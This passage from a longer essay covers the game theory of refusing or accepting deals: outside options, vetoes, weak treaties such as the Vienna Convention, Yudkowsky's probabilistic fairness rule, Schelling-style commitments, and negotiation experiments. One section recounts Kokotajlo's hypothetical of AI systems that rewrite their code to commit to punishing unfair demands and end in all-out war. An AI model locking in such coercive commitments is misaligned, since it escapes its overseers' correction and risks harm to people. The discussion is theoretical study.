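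When a party's outside option is losing value, the other side has a reason to stall. If the other side matches the option today, it keeps 40. If it can delay until the option has fallen to 40, it keeps 50, which is worth 45 today. The party should insist on an answer now and take its outside option if it doesn't get 60, because its threat to leave is believable only while the option is still good.

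Parties can also overrate an alternative that may never arrive. If an outside option worth 70 has a 10% chance of arriving each year, waiting for it is worth about 33 today at the same discount factor. Fanning describes a 2017 model by Hwang and Li in which the seller makes all the offers and the buyer's outside option arrives randomly and publicly. Almost immediately, the seller offers a price that would leave a buyer with the lowest possible valuation indifferent between buying and waiting. In a similar model by Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2010), a second buyer may arrive, and the seller's profit falls to what she would get by waiting for that buyer. In both models, the possibility of a later alternative affects the price before anyone uses it.

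### When others can close the deal

The seller can replace the buyer who values the good at 100 with the rival who would pay 60. Under the outside option principle, that buyer can therefore gain at most 40, the difference between what the sale is worth with each of them. If the rival would pay 90, the limit is 10. If the rival would pay only 30, the buyer keeps 50, as if there were no rival. A party considering refusal can estimate its own limit by asking how much the others would lose if they went ahead without it.

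The bargaining procedure can protect a party who is replaceable. Abreu and Manea describe one in which a buyer who rejects an offer gets to make the next one. The seller then can't turn to a rival buyer without delay, and she can't expect more than 50 from the high-value buyer even if the rival would pay 60.

Laboratory experiments suggest that even one substitute makes a large difference. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, had 238 students in Zurich play versions of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 units, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In two versions, several responders saw the same offer and the proposer needed only one to accept. If more than one accepted, the computer picked one at random to receive the offered share.

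The average accepted offer was 42.7 with a single responder, 25.5 with two and 16.2 with five. The gap between one responder and several grew as the students gained experience, and by the last of 20 rounds the averages were 41.1, 18.8 and 13.8. Fischbacher and colleagues also had two proposers compete for one responder, who got 70.3 on average and 77.8 in the last round.

If everyone had been rational and cared only about money, the offers would have been 1 or less with any number of responders. Single responders got much more because they were prepared to reject unfair offers and proposers knew it. An offer of less than 25 to a single responder had an 80 to 100% chance of being rejected. With two responders, the chance that both would reject such an offer was 5 to 50%.

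Part of this drop is arithmetic. If each responder independently rejects an offer with probability 0.7, a proposer facing one responder has a 70% chance of getting nothing. With two responders the chance is 49%, and with five it is 17%. But responders were also less willing to refuse when they had competitors. Lone responders rejected every offer below 10, while those with competitors rejected 50 to 78% of such offers. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute most of this change to what responders expected their rivals to do. A person who rejects a low offer to punish the proposer fails to do so if someone else accepts it, and also gives up the chance of the money.

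The responders could not talk to each other, and the computer rematched them every round, so the experiment measures the leverage of responders who each decide alone. Five responders who could commit to refusing together would have had as much power to stop the deal as a single responder, but each would have been tempted to take the offer anyway.

When everyone must agree, one party can block a deal even if all the others are willing. If each of five parties independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.8, at least one will accept almost every time, but all five will accept only 33% of the time. It is less clear how much a lone refuser can get in return for agreeing, because the other four can block the deal too. Abreu and Manea cite a 1985 model by Herrero in which several players take turns proposing a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts. The model has many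 possible equilibria, so theory alone doesn't settle how much a party can gain from its veto.

A veto also loses much of its value if the others can make a separate agreement. Suppose five parties could share 100 if they all agreed, and an equal split would give each of them 20. If four of them could produce 90 without the fifth, they would have no reason to accept less than 90 in total, so the fifth could hold out for at most 10.

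## Does accepting a weak agreement make a stronger one harder to get?

Like Aruna's renewing lease, most laws and treaties stay in force until the parties agree to replace them, so a deal signed today becomes the default in the next talks and can last longer than its makers intended. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, mention the Barnett formula, which adjusts public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The British government introduced it in 1978 as a temporary measure and has used it ever since.

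### A half-measure on a policy line

Suppose a policy can take any value along a line. A reformer wants 10, and the default is 0. Nothing passes without the consent of a veto holder, such as a legislator with the deciding vote. The veto holder's ideal is 1, and they accept any proposal at least as close to it as the default is. The default is 1 away, so the veto holder will accept at most 2. In general, a veto holder with ideal r who faces a lower default s will accept at most 2r − s.

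Next period, an election may permanently move the veto holder's ideal to 4. The reformer could then get 2 × 4 − 0 = 8 from a default of 0, but only 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 from a default of 2. The half-measure has made the veto holder less unhappy with existing policy, so it will not accept a new policy as far from its ideal.

A reformer who refuses the half-measure gives up 2 now and gains 2 in each later period if the shift comes. If the shift doesn't come, the reformer can still take the 2 next period and loses nothing more. With a 0.3 chance of the shift and five later periods, the expected gain without discounting is 0.3 × 2 × 5 = 3, which is more than the 2 given up, so refusing is worthwhile. The gain falls to about 2.2 with a discount factor δ of 0.9, and to 1.6 with δ at 0.8, which is too little to justify refusing. If there are only three later periods, even a perfectly patient reformer should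 accept.

In this calculation, every step along the line is equally valuable. Buisseret and Bernhardt assume instead that a party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. Moving from 0 to 2 then reduces the reformer's loss from 100 to 64, while moving from 6 to 8 reduces it only from 16 to 4. By refusing, the reformer gives up 36 for an expected gain of 0.3 × 12 × 5 = 18, so it should accept unless the chance of the shift is above 0.6. People who mainly want to end the worst of a problem therefore have more reason to accept a half-measure than people who value the last steps as much as the first.

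### What the reformer has to expect from the future

Buisseret and Bernhardt study this choice in a two-period model. In each period, a proposer puts forward a policy and a veto holder accepts or rejects it. An election between the periods may replace either of them, so a reformer cannot be sure of setting the agenda later or of facing a friendlier veto holder.

A reformer may hold back because the next veto holder could be friendlier, as in the example, or because the next government could be hostile. If an opponent who wants −10 takes over the agenda and the veto holder's ideal moves to −2, the opponent can push policy from 0 to −4. If the reformer had already moved policy to 2, the veto holder would be less satisfied with the existing policy and would accept −6.

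The prospect of deadlock favours accepting a weak agreement. If the reformer keeps the agenda but the veto holder's ideal moves to −2, the veto holder will block any further reform. A reformer who accepted the half-measure then has 2 in every later period, while one who refused it has 0. In the example with equally valuable steps, a 0.3 chance of this deadlock would cancel the expected gain of 3 from refusing. Refusal is better only if the probability of the friendly shift exceeds that of the deadlock by more than 0.2.

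In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, a reformer holds back only under fairly demanding conditions. Suppose the reformer's and the opponent's ideal policies lie 10 away from the current veto holder's, on opposite sides, and those of possible new veto holders lie 2 away. A reformer who hopes for a bigger step later will stop short of the current veto holder's ideal only if a hostile new veto holder is at most 0.6 times as likely as a friendly one and the reformer is confident enough of keeping control of the agenda. If a hostile one is more likely, the reformer may still hold back, but only to limit the damage from a later reversal, and only if its own hold on the agenda is weak.

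### Why opponents offer small concessions

An opponent of reform can do the same calculation. Suppose an opponent who wants policy at 0 controls the agenda today and expects to lose it to the reformer next period. If the opponent leaves policy at 0, there is a 0.3 chance that it will jump to 8 and stay there. If the opponent concedes 2 now, any jump will stop at 6. Conceding leaves the opponent worse off by 2 today but better off by an expected 3 later.

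Buisseret and Bernhardt find that an opponent of reform may propose more reform than a reformer would. This happens when a reformer will probably set the agenda next, a friendly veto holder is more likely than not, and both sides put enough weight on the future. The reformer waits because a larger step may be possible later, while the opponent proposes some reform now to make that later step smaller.

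A veto holder that looks ahead may agree to large concessions for the same reason. Suppose its ideal policy is 1. It would reject a policy of 4 if it cared only about today. But if it expects a successor whose ideal is 4, accepting 4 will keep policy there, whereas refusing may lead to 8.

Buisseret and Bernhardt use this reasoning to explain why a Conservative government passed Britain's Second Reform Act in 1867, which extended the vote to part of the working class. They cite G. D. H. Cole's view that the Act postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1958, another Conservative government passed the Life Peerages Act, which let people without hereditary titles, including women, join the House of Lords. The Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell objected that the bill gave the chamber "a cloak of respectability" and left its powers unchanged. Forty years later, the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie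 wrote that his party's reforms had protected the Lords from those who wanted to abolish it. His account is somewhat credible because it came from the side that benefited, but it cannot show that the Lords would have been abolished without the Act.

Some Labour politicians acted on Gaitskell's worry in 1969, when their own government tried to restrict the voting rights of hereditary peers and weaken the Lords' power to delay laws. Abolitionists led by Michael Foot helped defeat the bill because they feared that a reformed chamber would last longer. They gave up a limited reform, which corresponds to the 2 in the example, but the shift they were waiting for never came. Parliament has still not abolished the Lords, and most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999.

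### Why governments sign weak treaties

A government may offer a weak treaty even when its partners would accept a stronger one. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2020) attribute this to elections. They define a weak treaty as one that a country may or may not comply with. They explain that an incumbent gains no electoral advantage from a strong treaty or from having no treaty, because either candidate would then behave in much the same way after the election.

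Suppose that complying with an environmental treaty would cost a country 10. The incumbent values the environmental benefit at 8 and the challenger values it at 3. Without a treaty, neither would cut emissions. Both would comply if the penalty for breaking the treaty were 8, but only the incumbent would if it were 4. If most voters want the country to comply, the incumbent does best with the weaker penalty, because it gives those voters a reason to re-elect the incumbent. According to a news release on the paper carried by Newswise, the bias towards weak treaties applies to parties of all political leanings.

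If a government wants a treaty partly because the treaty is weak, a foreign government's refusal will not lead it to offer a stronger version, at least until the election is over. The foreign government may refuse because it supposes that its counterpart is holding something back for a later round.

Battaglini and Harstad also conclude that electoral motives lead to overambitious treaties, which rely too much on technology and too little on sanctions to secure compliance. A treaty can therefore set an ambitious target and still be weak. Its effect on the default also depends on who wins the next election, because a government that ignores the treaty leaves policy unchanged.

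### Does a weak measure reduce the demand for a strong one?

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a climate bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. TheClean.org, a coalition of renewable energy campaigners, opposed it. The coalition worried that people would see a signing ceremony, conclude that the problem was solved and stop pressing their representatives for more. The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody learned whether the coalition was right.

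A weak agreement may pre-empt a stronger one by reducing public pressure for it, rather than by changing how the veto holder compares an agreement with the default. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can prevent a law by restraining themselves voluntarily, because it is costly for consumers to organise and demand one. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If the firms do nothing, consumers campaign and gain 6. If the firms voluntarily take measures worth 6, a law would add only 4, which just covers the cost of the campaign, so consumers have no reason to start one.

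Consumers are no worse off in this example, and the firms avoid the full cost of the law. Maxwell and colleagues also find that, under some conditions, self-regulation harms nobody once the costs of influencing policy are included. The size of the concession depends on how much it would cost consumers to campaign. If a campaign cost them only 1, the firms would have to offer measures worth 9. Campaigners with low costs can therefore get a good deal more from a voluntary agreement, provided the firms know those costs are low.

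Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this argument with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat increased. This is evidence that pressure produces voluntary concessions, but it doesn't show whether the concessions then prevented laws.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to such concessions, in this case voluntary environmental programmes by firms. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The results for activists and officials matter most, because a law is unlikely to pass if the people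 who would draft it and campaign for it lose interest.

Experiments on carbon taxes show how large the effect can be. In one, 201 paid online participants imagined being policymakers. When they could only decide whether to introduce a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, 70% supported it. When they could also enrol households in a green energy plan by default, with the right to opt out, support for the tax fell to 55%, although participants could choose both. Support fell less in a repeat with 800 people, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the description stressed the tax's costs. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant at the 5% level.

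A further test ruled out a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once. The green energy plan reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but a plan to enrol employees in pensions left it at 44%. Support for the tax also depended on the order of the decisions. It was 61% among participants who decided on the tax first and 43% among those who decided on the energy plan first. Support for the energy plan was about 86% in either order, so the strong measure did not reduce demand for the weak one. Even among 641 graduates of a public policy school, support for the tax was 76% when it came first and 59% when it came second.

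This happened partly because participants overrated the easy measure, the energy plan, which they generally thought would reduce emissions at least as much as the tax. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when the tax came first and 60% when the energy plan came first. When the plan came first but participants also learned how little it would achieve, support for the tax was 72%. This information hardly changed how much they liked the plan.

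All these choices were hypothetical, and participants made them within minutes of each other. A campaign for a law takes years, and the public may lose its enthusiasm for a weak measure as the problem continues. Other survey experiments found the opposite effect, that announcing voluntary changes in corporate practice can increase public support for a law requiring them, depending on people's political orientation. One explanation is that the announcement leads people to see the issue as one that needs regulation.

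Self-regulation that pre-empts a law can do harm even if the law eventually passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulators, firms and boycotts together, concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

### How a weak agreement can lead to a stronger one

The case for accepting a weak agreement is that it can change what the parties want and can do. An agreement that only requires countries to report their emissions produces figures that later negotiators can use to set limits and check compliance. Regular meetings give officials a reason to keep working on a problem after the public loses interest. Companies that have already paid to meet a modest standard may want a stricter law, because it would bind competitors who have paid nothing. Firms that sell cleaner substitutes also gain from stricter rules and can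 lobby for them. If the costs prove lower than opponents feared, a party with a veto may accept terms it would once have blocked.

The treaties on the ozone layer are the best-known example. In the early 1980s, governments disagreed about how to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators that were suspected of destroying ozone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict their use in spray cans. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its producers were not using in full. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore set no limits on CFCs. Governments promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and continue negotiating, with the aim of adopting a protocol on CFCs in 1987.

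The negotiators kept to the schedule they had agreed in 1985. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. If the United States and its allies had refused to sign anything without limits on CFCs in 1985, the negotiators would have lost at least the agreed programme of research and talks.

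It is harder to say how much the Vienna Convention contributed to the later success. Less than two months after governments adopted it, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits. These developments would have increased pressure for a treaty even without the convention, but because of it, negotiations were already under way. Governments used a similar design for the 1992 climate convention, but global greenhouse gas emissions have continued to rise.

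### First step or substitute?

The policy-line example can show how much a weak agreement would have to help. So far the chance of the shift has been 0.3 whether the reformer accepts or refuses, and Buisseret and Bernhardt similarly assume that today's policy does not affect who holds power later. Now suppose that accepting changes this chance to p. After accepting, the reformer can expect 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p, in each later period. After refusing, it can expect 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.8. Over five periods, the gain from refusing is

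5 × (3.8 − 2 − 4p) = 9 − 20p,

which is more than the cost of 2 only if p is below 0.35.

The reformer should therefore sign the weak agreement if doing so raises the chance of the shift by more than five percentage points, even though signing worsens its default. If signing instead makes the public complacent and lowers the chance to 0.2, refusal gains 5 and is the better choice.

The contents of a weak agreement give some indication of whether it will make a stronger one easier or harder to get. The Vienna Convention left the disputed question open and specified when governments should return to it. A weak agreement that instead capped production capacity above existing output would have cost producers little and let governments say they had regulated CFCs. Those who wanted cuts would then have had to bargain against the cap in 1987.

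How easily a weak agreement can be strengthened also depends on its rules for revision. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments must review the limits regularly, and a two-thirds majority can tighten them for chemicals already on the list without each country having to ratify the change. If every party had to consent to each revision, the least willing one could hold the others to the original terms.

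A reformer can also ask for an expiry date. If the half-measure of 2 lapses after one period, the default returns to 0, and the reformer can still get 8 if the veto holder's ideal moves to 4. The reformer gets the half-measure now without weakening its later bargaining position, but loses it if the next talks end in deadlock. An expiry date therefore suits a reformer who expects conditions to improve, while one who expects them to get worse should want the agreement to last.

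## Is there a sound rule for how often to refuse unfair terms?

So far, refusing terms better than the fallback has helped only when it changed something in a later round. A one-off ultimatum game has no later round. If the proposer offers 1 out of 10, the responder gets 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the refusal condition favours accepting. But a proposer who knows the responder will accept anything has no reason to offer more than 1, while one who knows the responder will refuse anything below 5 would offer 5.

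A policy of refusing unfair terms can therefore benefit the responder even though each actual refusal is a loss, because the policy attracts better offers. It only requires the proposer to know or predict what the responder will do, whereas reputation depends on repeated observation.

### Binding oneself in advance

A responder who merely announces such a policy still does better by accepting an offer of 1 than by refusing it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that negotiators can make the announcement believable by giving up their freedom to accept. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or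 keep the house.

The seller might still get out of this by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party would probably agree, since it wins nothing if the house goes for $16,000. A commitment is therefore stronger when nobody who could release the negotiator can be reached. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose board has set a limit and cannot meet again for months. In another example, union leaders persuade their members that any competent negotiator would get close to $2, and then can't accept $1.60 without risking their own positions. These tactics work only if the other side can see the commitment.

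Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent doesn't need such devices. Under updateless decision theory, for example, an agent asks which policy would have been best to adopt before it knew its situation, and follows that policy even when doing so loses in a particular case. This is easiest to imagine for computer programs that can read each other's code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, studied such programs in a game where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They built programs that can cooperate with programs unlike themselves, but never cooperate with one that defects. People can't inspect each other's reasoning like this, so they usually need a commitment device or a track record.

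### Refusing just often enough

A responder who rejects every offer below 5 gives proposers a reason to be fair, but both get nothing if an unfair offer comes anyway, perhaps because the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a less wasteful principle, under which a party can accept an unfair bargain if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

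In Yudkowsky's example, two players play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player insists on defecting in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first player 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky argues that the second player should refuse, because no one would offer a better bargain to a player known to accept this one. But the second player could accept a bargain that gave it 10 and its opponent 11, since the opponent would have done better with the fair 12.

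The ultimatum game has no such bargain in between, because the players either divide the whole 10 or get nothing. Yudkowsky later used chance to create one. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better to offer 5. A proposer who offers x keeps 10 − x if the responder accepts, and a proposer who offers 5 keeps 5. If the responder accepts x with probability p, the unfair offer does not pay as long as

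p(10 − x) < 5, which means p < 5/(10 − x).

The responder therefore accepts an offer of 4 with a probability just under 5/6, or 83%, and an offer of 2 with a probability just under 5/8, or 62.5%. The responder accepts even an offer of 1 more than half the time. This gives the responder about 3.3 on average from an offer of 4 and 1.25 from an offer of 2, whereas always refusing them would give nothing. Yudkowsky also recommends a larger margin for worse offers, so that the proposer always gains by being less unfair. For example, accepting 4 with a probability of 80% would leave the proposer with 4.8 on average, and accepting 2 with a probability of 55% would leave 4.4.

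The responder can refuse less often if a breakdown hurts the proposer. Suppose a failed deal would cost the proposer 20, as a long strike might. The proposer then gains from offering 4 only if 6p − 20(1 − p) is more than 5, so the responder can accept that offer up to 96% of the time.

Few negotiators would roll a die to decide, but a union that puts every offer to a members' vote may come close to this rule. Members are more likely to reject a poor offer than a decent one, and the leaders can't be sure of the result.

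### When the other side doubts the policy or can try again

The rule leaves the proposer with almost as much on average from an unfair offer as from a fair one, so a small doubt about whether the responder follows it can make unfair offers more profitable. Suppose half of all responders follow the rule, the rest accept anything, and proposers can't tell them apart. An offer of 1 then succeeds 78% of the time and earns the proposer 7 on average. To make that offer less profitable than a fair one, the first group would have to accept it less than 11% of the time. They would have to accept an offer of 4 less than 67% of the time, instead of the rule's 83%. According to a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the penalty must in general be steep enough that a few exploitable parties don't make unfair demands worthwhile. A party whose policy is not well known therefore has to refuse more often than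 the rule suggests.

The formula also assumes that the offer is final. Suppose the proposer can open with 1 and offer 5 in the next round if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts the 1 with probability 5/9 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the proposer earns 9 × 5/9 + 4.5 × 4/9 = 7 on average, compared with 5 from opening with a fair offer. Opening with 4 would earn the proposer less than opening with 5 only if the responder accepted the 4 less than a third of the time. A responder who expects 5 in the next round should always refuse 4, because 5 then is worth 4.5 now.

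A responder could try to prevent this by vowing to end the talks after one refusal. But the proposer may have a good reason to return, such as finding that its alternative was worse than it had thought, and the responder often can't tell that from a tactic. The rule therefore suits a last offer better than an opening one.

Yudkowsky adds that the penalty has to account for the proposer's other options. If the proposer can take the same offer of 4 to a second responder, and each responder accepts it 5/6 of the time, at least one will accept 97% of the time and the proposer will earn 5.8 on average. The two responders could deter the offer by each accepting it less than 59% of the time. But if the second responder accepts any offer, the first can't deter it.

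### When the sides disagree about what is fair

The formula does not show why 5 is fair. A responder who considered 9 fair could use the same formula to justify accepting an offer of 5 only one time in five. Yudkowsky acknowledges this gap and assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a formal version of his idea, also assumes that each player already has a set of outcomes they consider fair.

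More deals fail under the rule when these ideas of fairness are further apart. Suppose two parties have 100 to divide and each thinks it deserves 60. If one demands 60, the other thinks 40 would be fair and accepts with a probability just under 40/60, or two thirds. About a third of the deals fail, although both sides would have gained from every one of them. The proposer could instead offer the responder 60, but if it follows the same rule, it would do so at most two thirds of the time, to avoid rewarding what it sees as an excessive claim.

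| Share each side thinks it deserves | Highest chance of agreement | Average payoff per side, if they take turns proposing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 55 | 82% | 41 |
| 60 | 67% | 33 |
| 70 | 43% | 21 |

A party can't gain by exaggerating what it deserves, as long as the other side keeps its own view of what is fair. If the responder raises its claim from 60 to 70 while the proposer still demands 60, the chance of agreement falls from 67% to 50%, and the responder's average payoff falls from 27 to 20. But if the proposer lowers its demand whenever the responder refuses, the responder has a reason to exaggerate.

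In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. In the example, both would get 40, instead of an average of 33, and 20 would be wasted. This works only if they can agree on a deal that leaves part of the gain unused. Each side's claim would also affect only the other's payoff, so a spiteful party could raise its claim to 70 and cut its opponent to 30, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version wastes more, but a party that harms its opponent this way also loses.

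Some models give the parties a reason to settle on a particular split even if they don't agree on what is fair. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), two players choose how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of a breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, unless one player is more averse to risk and so gets less. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that when neither side is likely to be held to its commitment, outcomes approach a general form of Nash's solution. A party could use these results to defend its idea of a fair share, but a counterpart with a different standard need not accept them.

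### The race to commit first

Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If each side knows the worst terms the other would accept, whoever says the words first wins. The other side can then only take the offer or leave it, and does better by taking it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this gives both sides a reason to commit too early. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in once it learns of the other side's credible commitment, so it wants to make its own first. The order in which the agents learn about each other matters more than clock time. Schelling had similarly noted that a negotiator who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, because the other side's announcements cannot deter them.

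In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by Nash's solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. Suppose they have 100 to divide and one of them can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 67 to the one that can use everything and 33 to the other, which is two thirds of each one's maximum. Each standard is defensible, but systems committed to different ones would never agree. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone to this than people because they could commit simply by altering their code. He is not certain that it will be a serious problem.

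Yudkowsky replies that his rule gives nobody a reason to hurry. A responder who considers 5 fair accepts a demand for 6 with a probability just under 5/6, whether the proposer just thought of it or committed to it years earlier. In the example of the two standards, a demand for 67 would succeed just under 75% of the time, so the parties would avoid most of the conflict.

Critics answer that the proposer can use the same argument and commit to demanding 6 without considering the responder's policy, hoping that enough responders will adapt. Each side wants the other to adapt, and no accepted decision theory determines which should. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents avoid the race by not simulating each other until they have committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the narrower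 claim that a small overlap between commitments need not lead to disaster.

### When both sides commit

Schelling also describes two negotiators who bargain by letter and whose offers become binding when signed. Both may sign before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. Vincent Crawford modelled this possibility formally in 1982, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) restates his model in a simpler form. Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns what backing down would cost it. With probability q, the cost exceeds the whole sum at stake, so the party holds out. Otherwise, backing down is free. The probability that both hold out and get nothing is therefore at least q².

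Parties run this risk because their opponent will often be free to back down. Suppose each party has a 30% chance of being unable to back down (q = 0.3), and both would otherwise demand 50 out of 100. If one demands 70 instead and can't back down, an opponent who can does best to accept the remaining 30, so the greedier party gets 70 unless its opponent is also stuck, for an average of 49. If the greedier party can back down, it gets 50 when its opponent is stuck and 60 when both back down and share the difference, for an average of 57. Overall it expects 54.6, more than the 50 from an even split, although there is now a 9% chance of no deal. Dutta shows that every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse when q is below 0.5, and that an equilibrium with this risk exists for any q.

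The risk can disappear if both sides know what they would lose by backing down and the loss grows with the size of the concession. In Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), an excessive demand then strengthens the other side. Suppose each party loses 9 for every unit it concedes, and one of them claims 60 of 100. The other can safely claim 45. The claims exceed the total by 5, so either party would lose 45 by giving in. The party that claimed 45 would be left with 40 − 45 = −5, so it holds out. The party that claimed 60 would be left with 55 − 45 = 10, so it gives in. At this rate of loss, the only stable splits give each side between 47 and 53.

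Commitments to refuse low offers can cause longer delays when everyone has to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020) models negotiations in which each party can try to bind itself to reject any share below some threshold. Under a unanimity rule, agreement may have to wait until several of these attempts have failed.

Repeated dealings can make commitments less dangerous. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) studies two parties whose past agreements shape the status quo and who get nothing in any period when their commitments clash. If they are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to an equal share in almost every period. But these equilibria depend on what each side expects of the other, so neither can bring them about alone.

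Another proposal is a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that each party can see the other's demand and withdraw its own if the two are incompatible. This would have saved the sale in Schelling's example of the two letters, but it could start a new contest in which each side waits for the other to withdraw.

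## What do experiments and strikes show about the round after a refusal?

In the models so far, a refusal reveals information about the refuser or changes the refuser's alternatives. In experiments, a failed negotiation also leaves people annoyed and suspicious, and they carry those feelings into the next one.

### How negotiators react to an impasse

*Distributive spirals* (O'Connor and Arnold, 2001) reports three studies comparing negotiators whose talks had ended in an impasse with others who had reached agreement. Those without a deal thought they had performed badly, felt worse, and had a lower opinion of their counterpart and of the process. They were less willing to work with the counterpart again, and they planned to share less information and cooperate less. People who were confident of their ability to handle disputes did not show some of these effects.

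A 2005 follow-up by O'Connor, Arnold and Burris looked at the next negotiation itself rather than at feelings and plans. Negotiators who had reached an impasse the first time were more likely to reach another, or to settle on a deal worth less to the two sides together. A refusal can therefore reduce what a party can expect later, even if the other side is no tougher than before, because the two sides find fewer of the available gains.

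Few of these impasses were strategic refusals. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, point out that O'Connor and Arnold used extremely tight bargaining zones, where only a narrow range of terms suited both sides. This can produce impasses artificially. Someone who tries and fails to get a deal has reason to feel like a failure, while someone who walks out on purpose may feel fine. But the person they walk out on has also tried and failed to get a deal, and will decide what to offer next time.

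In their own experiment, Mertes and colleagues had participants negotiate with an assistant who followed a set pattern of concessions. Small concessions made an impasse more likely, mainly because they left the participant with less rather than because they broke the norm of returning a favour. Participants who faced small concessions became angry and concluded that the other side was unwilling to reach an agreement, which helped explain the impasses. Mertes and colleagues connect this to a well-known bias in which people blame a person for their behaviour because they don't see the constraints on that person. A party that refuses because it needs better terms therefore risks seeming unwilling to accept any terms.

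In *Factors affecting desire to negotiate again*, 115 pairs bargained by e-mail over an eight-issue property lease, and those who reached agreement were keener to negotiate with the same counterpart again. This is only a correlation. Pairs who got on well from the start may have been more likely both to agree and to want another round.

### Poor terms also do damage

A party deciding whether to refuse has to weigh this damage against what a poor agreement would do to the relationship. Reb (2008), in *The Influence of Past Negotiations on Negotiation Counterpart Preferences*, had 76 students negotiate a job offer and then asked whether they would like to negotiate with the same person again. Students who had gained more from the agreement were more willing, but the correlation was 0.32, so differences in gain accounted for only about 10% of the variation in willingness. Liking the counterpart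 was more strongly correlated with willingness, at 0.51, and explained much of the link between gain and willingness.

Reb then varied how difficult it was to reach a good agreement. Students who had faced a narrow range of acceptable terms were less keen to meet their counterpart again, even though the counterpart had not caused the difficulty. The effect disappeared once they learned how narrow the range had been. Reb studied agreements, but explaining the constraint might also help after a refusal. A company that turns down a price could show the supplier the budget that ruled it out, so that the supplier might blame the budget rather than the company's character.

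A one-sided result can also make the next talks more likely to fail. *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezso, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 392 people. In the first, pairs answered trivia questions and earned money for each correct answer. Some pairs split the money equally, while in others the person with more correct answers got all of it. The pairs then answered more questions and negotiated how to divide the new earnings. According to Carnegie Mellon University, pairs with the one-sided history reached an impasse about three times as often. The person who got nothing the first time can ask for compensation, while the person who got everything can treat the first division as a precedent.

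Dezso and colleagues found this effect only when the same two people met again. A party that accepted poor terms from one counterpart may therefore have little trouble with the next. The result gives some support to the claim that a bad deal spoils later bargaining, but the experimenters imposed the one-sided split, and someone who had agreed to poor terms might feel less entitled to compensation.

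Accepting a smaller share can even help in later bargaining. In another experiment, some participants bargaining for a union could see how much the firm's negotiator had earned in an earlier negotiation. Firms that had accepted less gained a reputation for fairness, and the two sides' proposals were then closer together.

These experiments show that both an impasse and a lopsided result can harm the next round. They do not show which does more harm, because none of them assigned some people to refuse a poor offer and others to accept the same one.

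### The pull towards agreement

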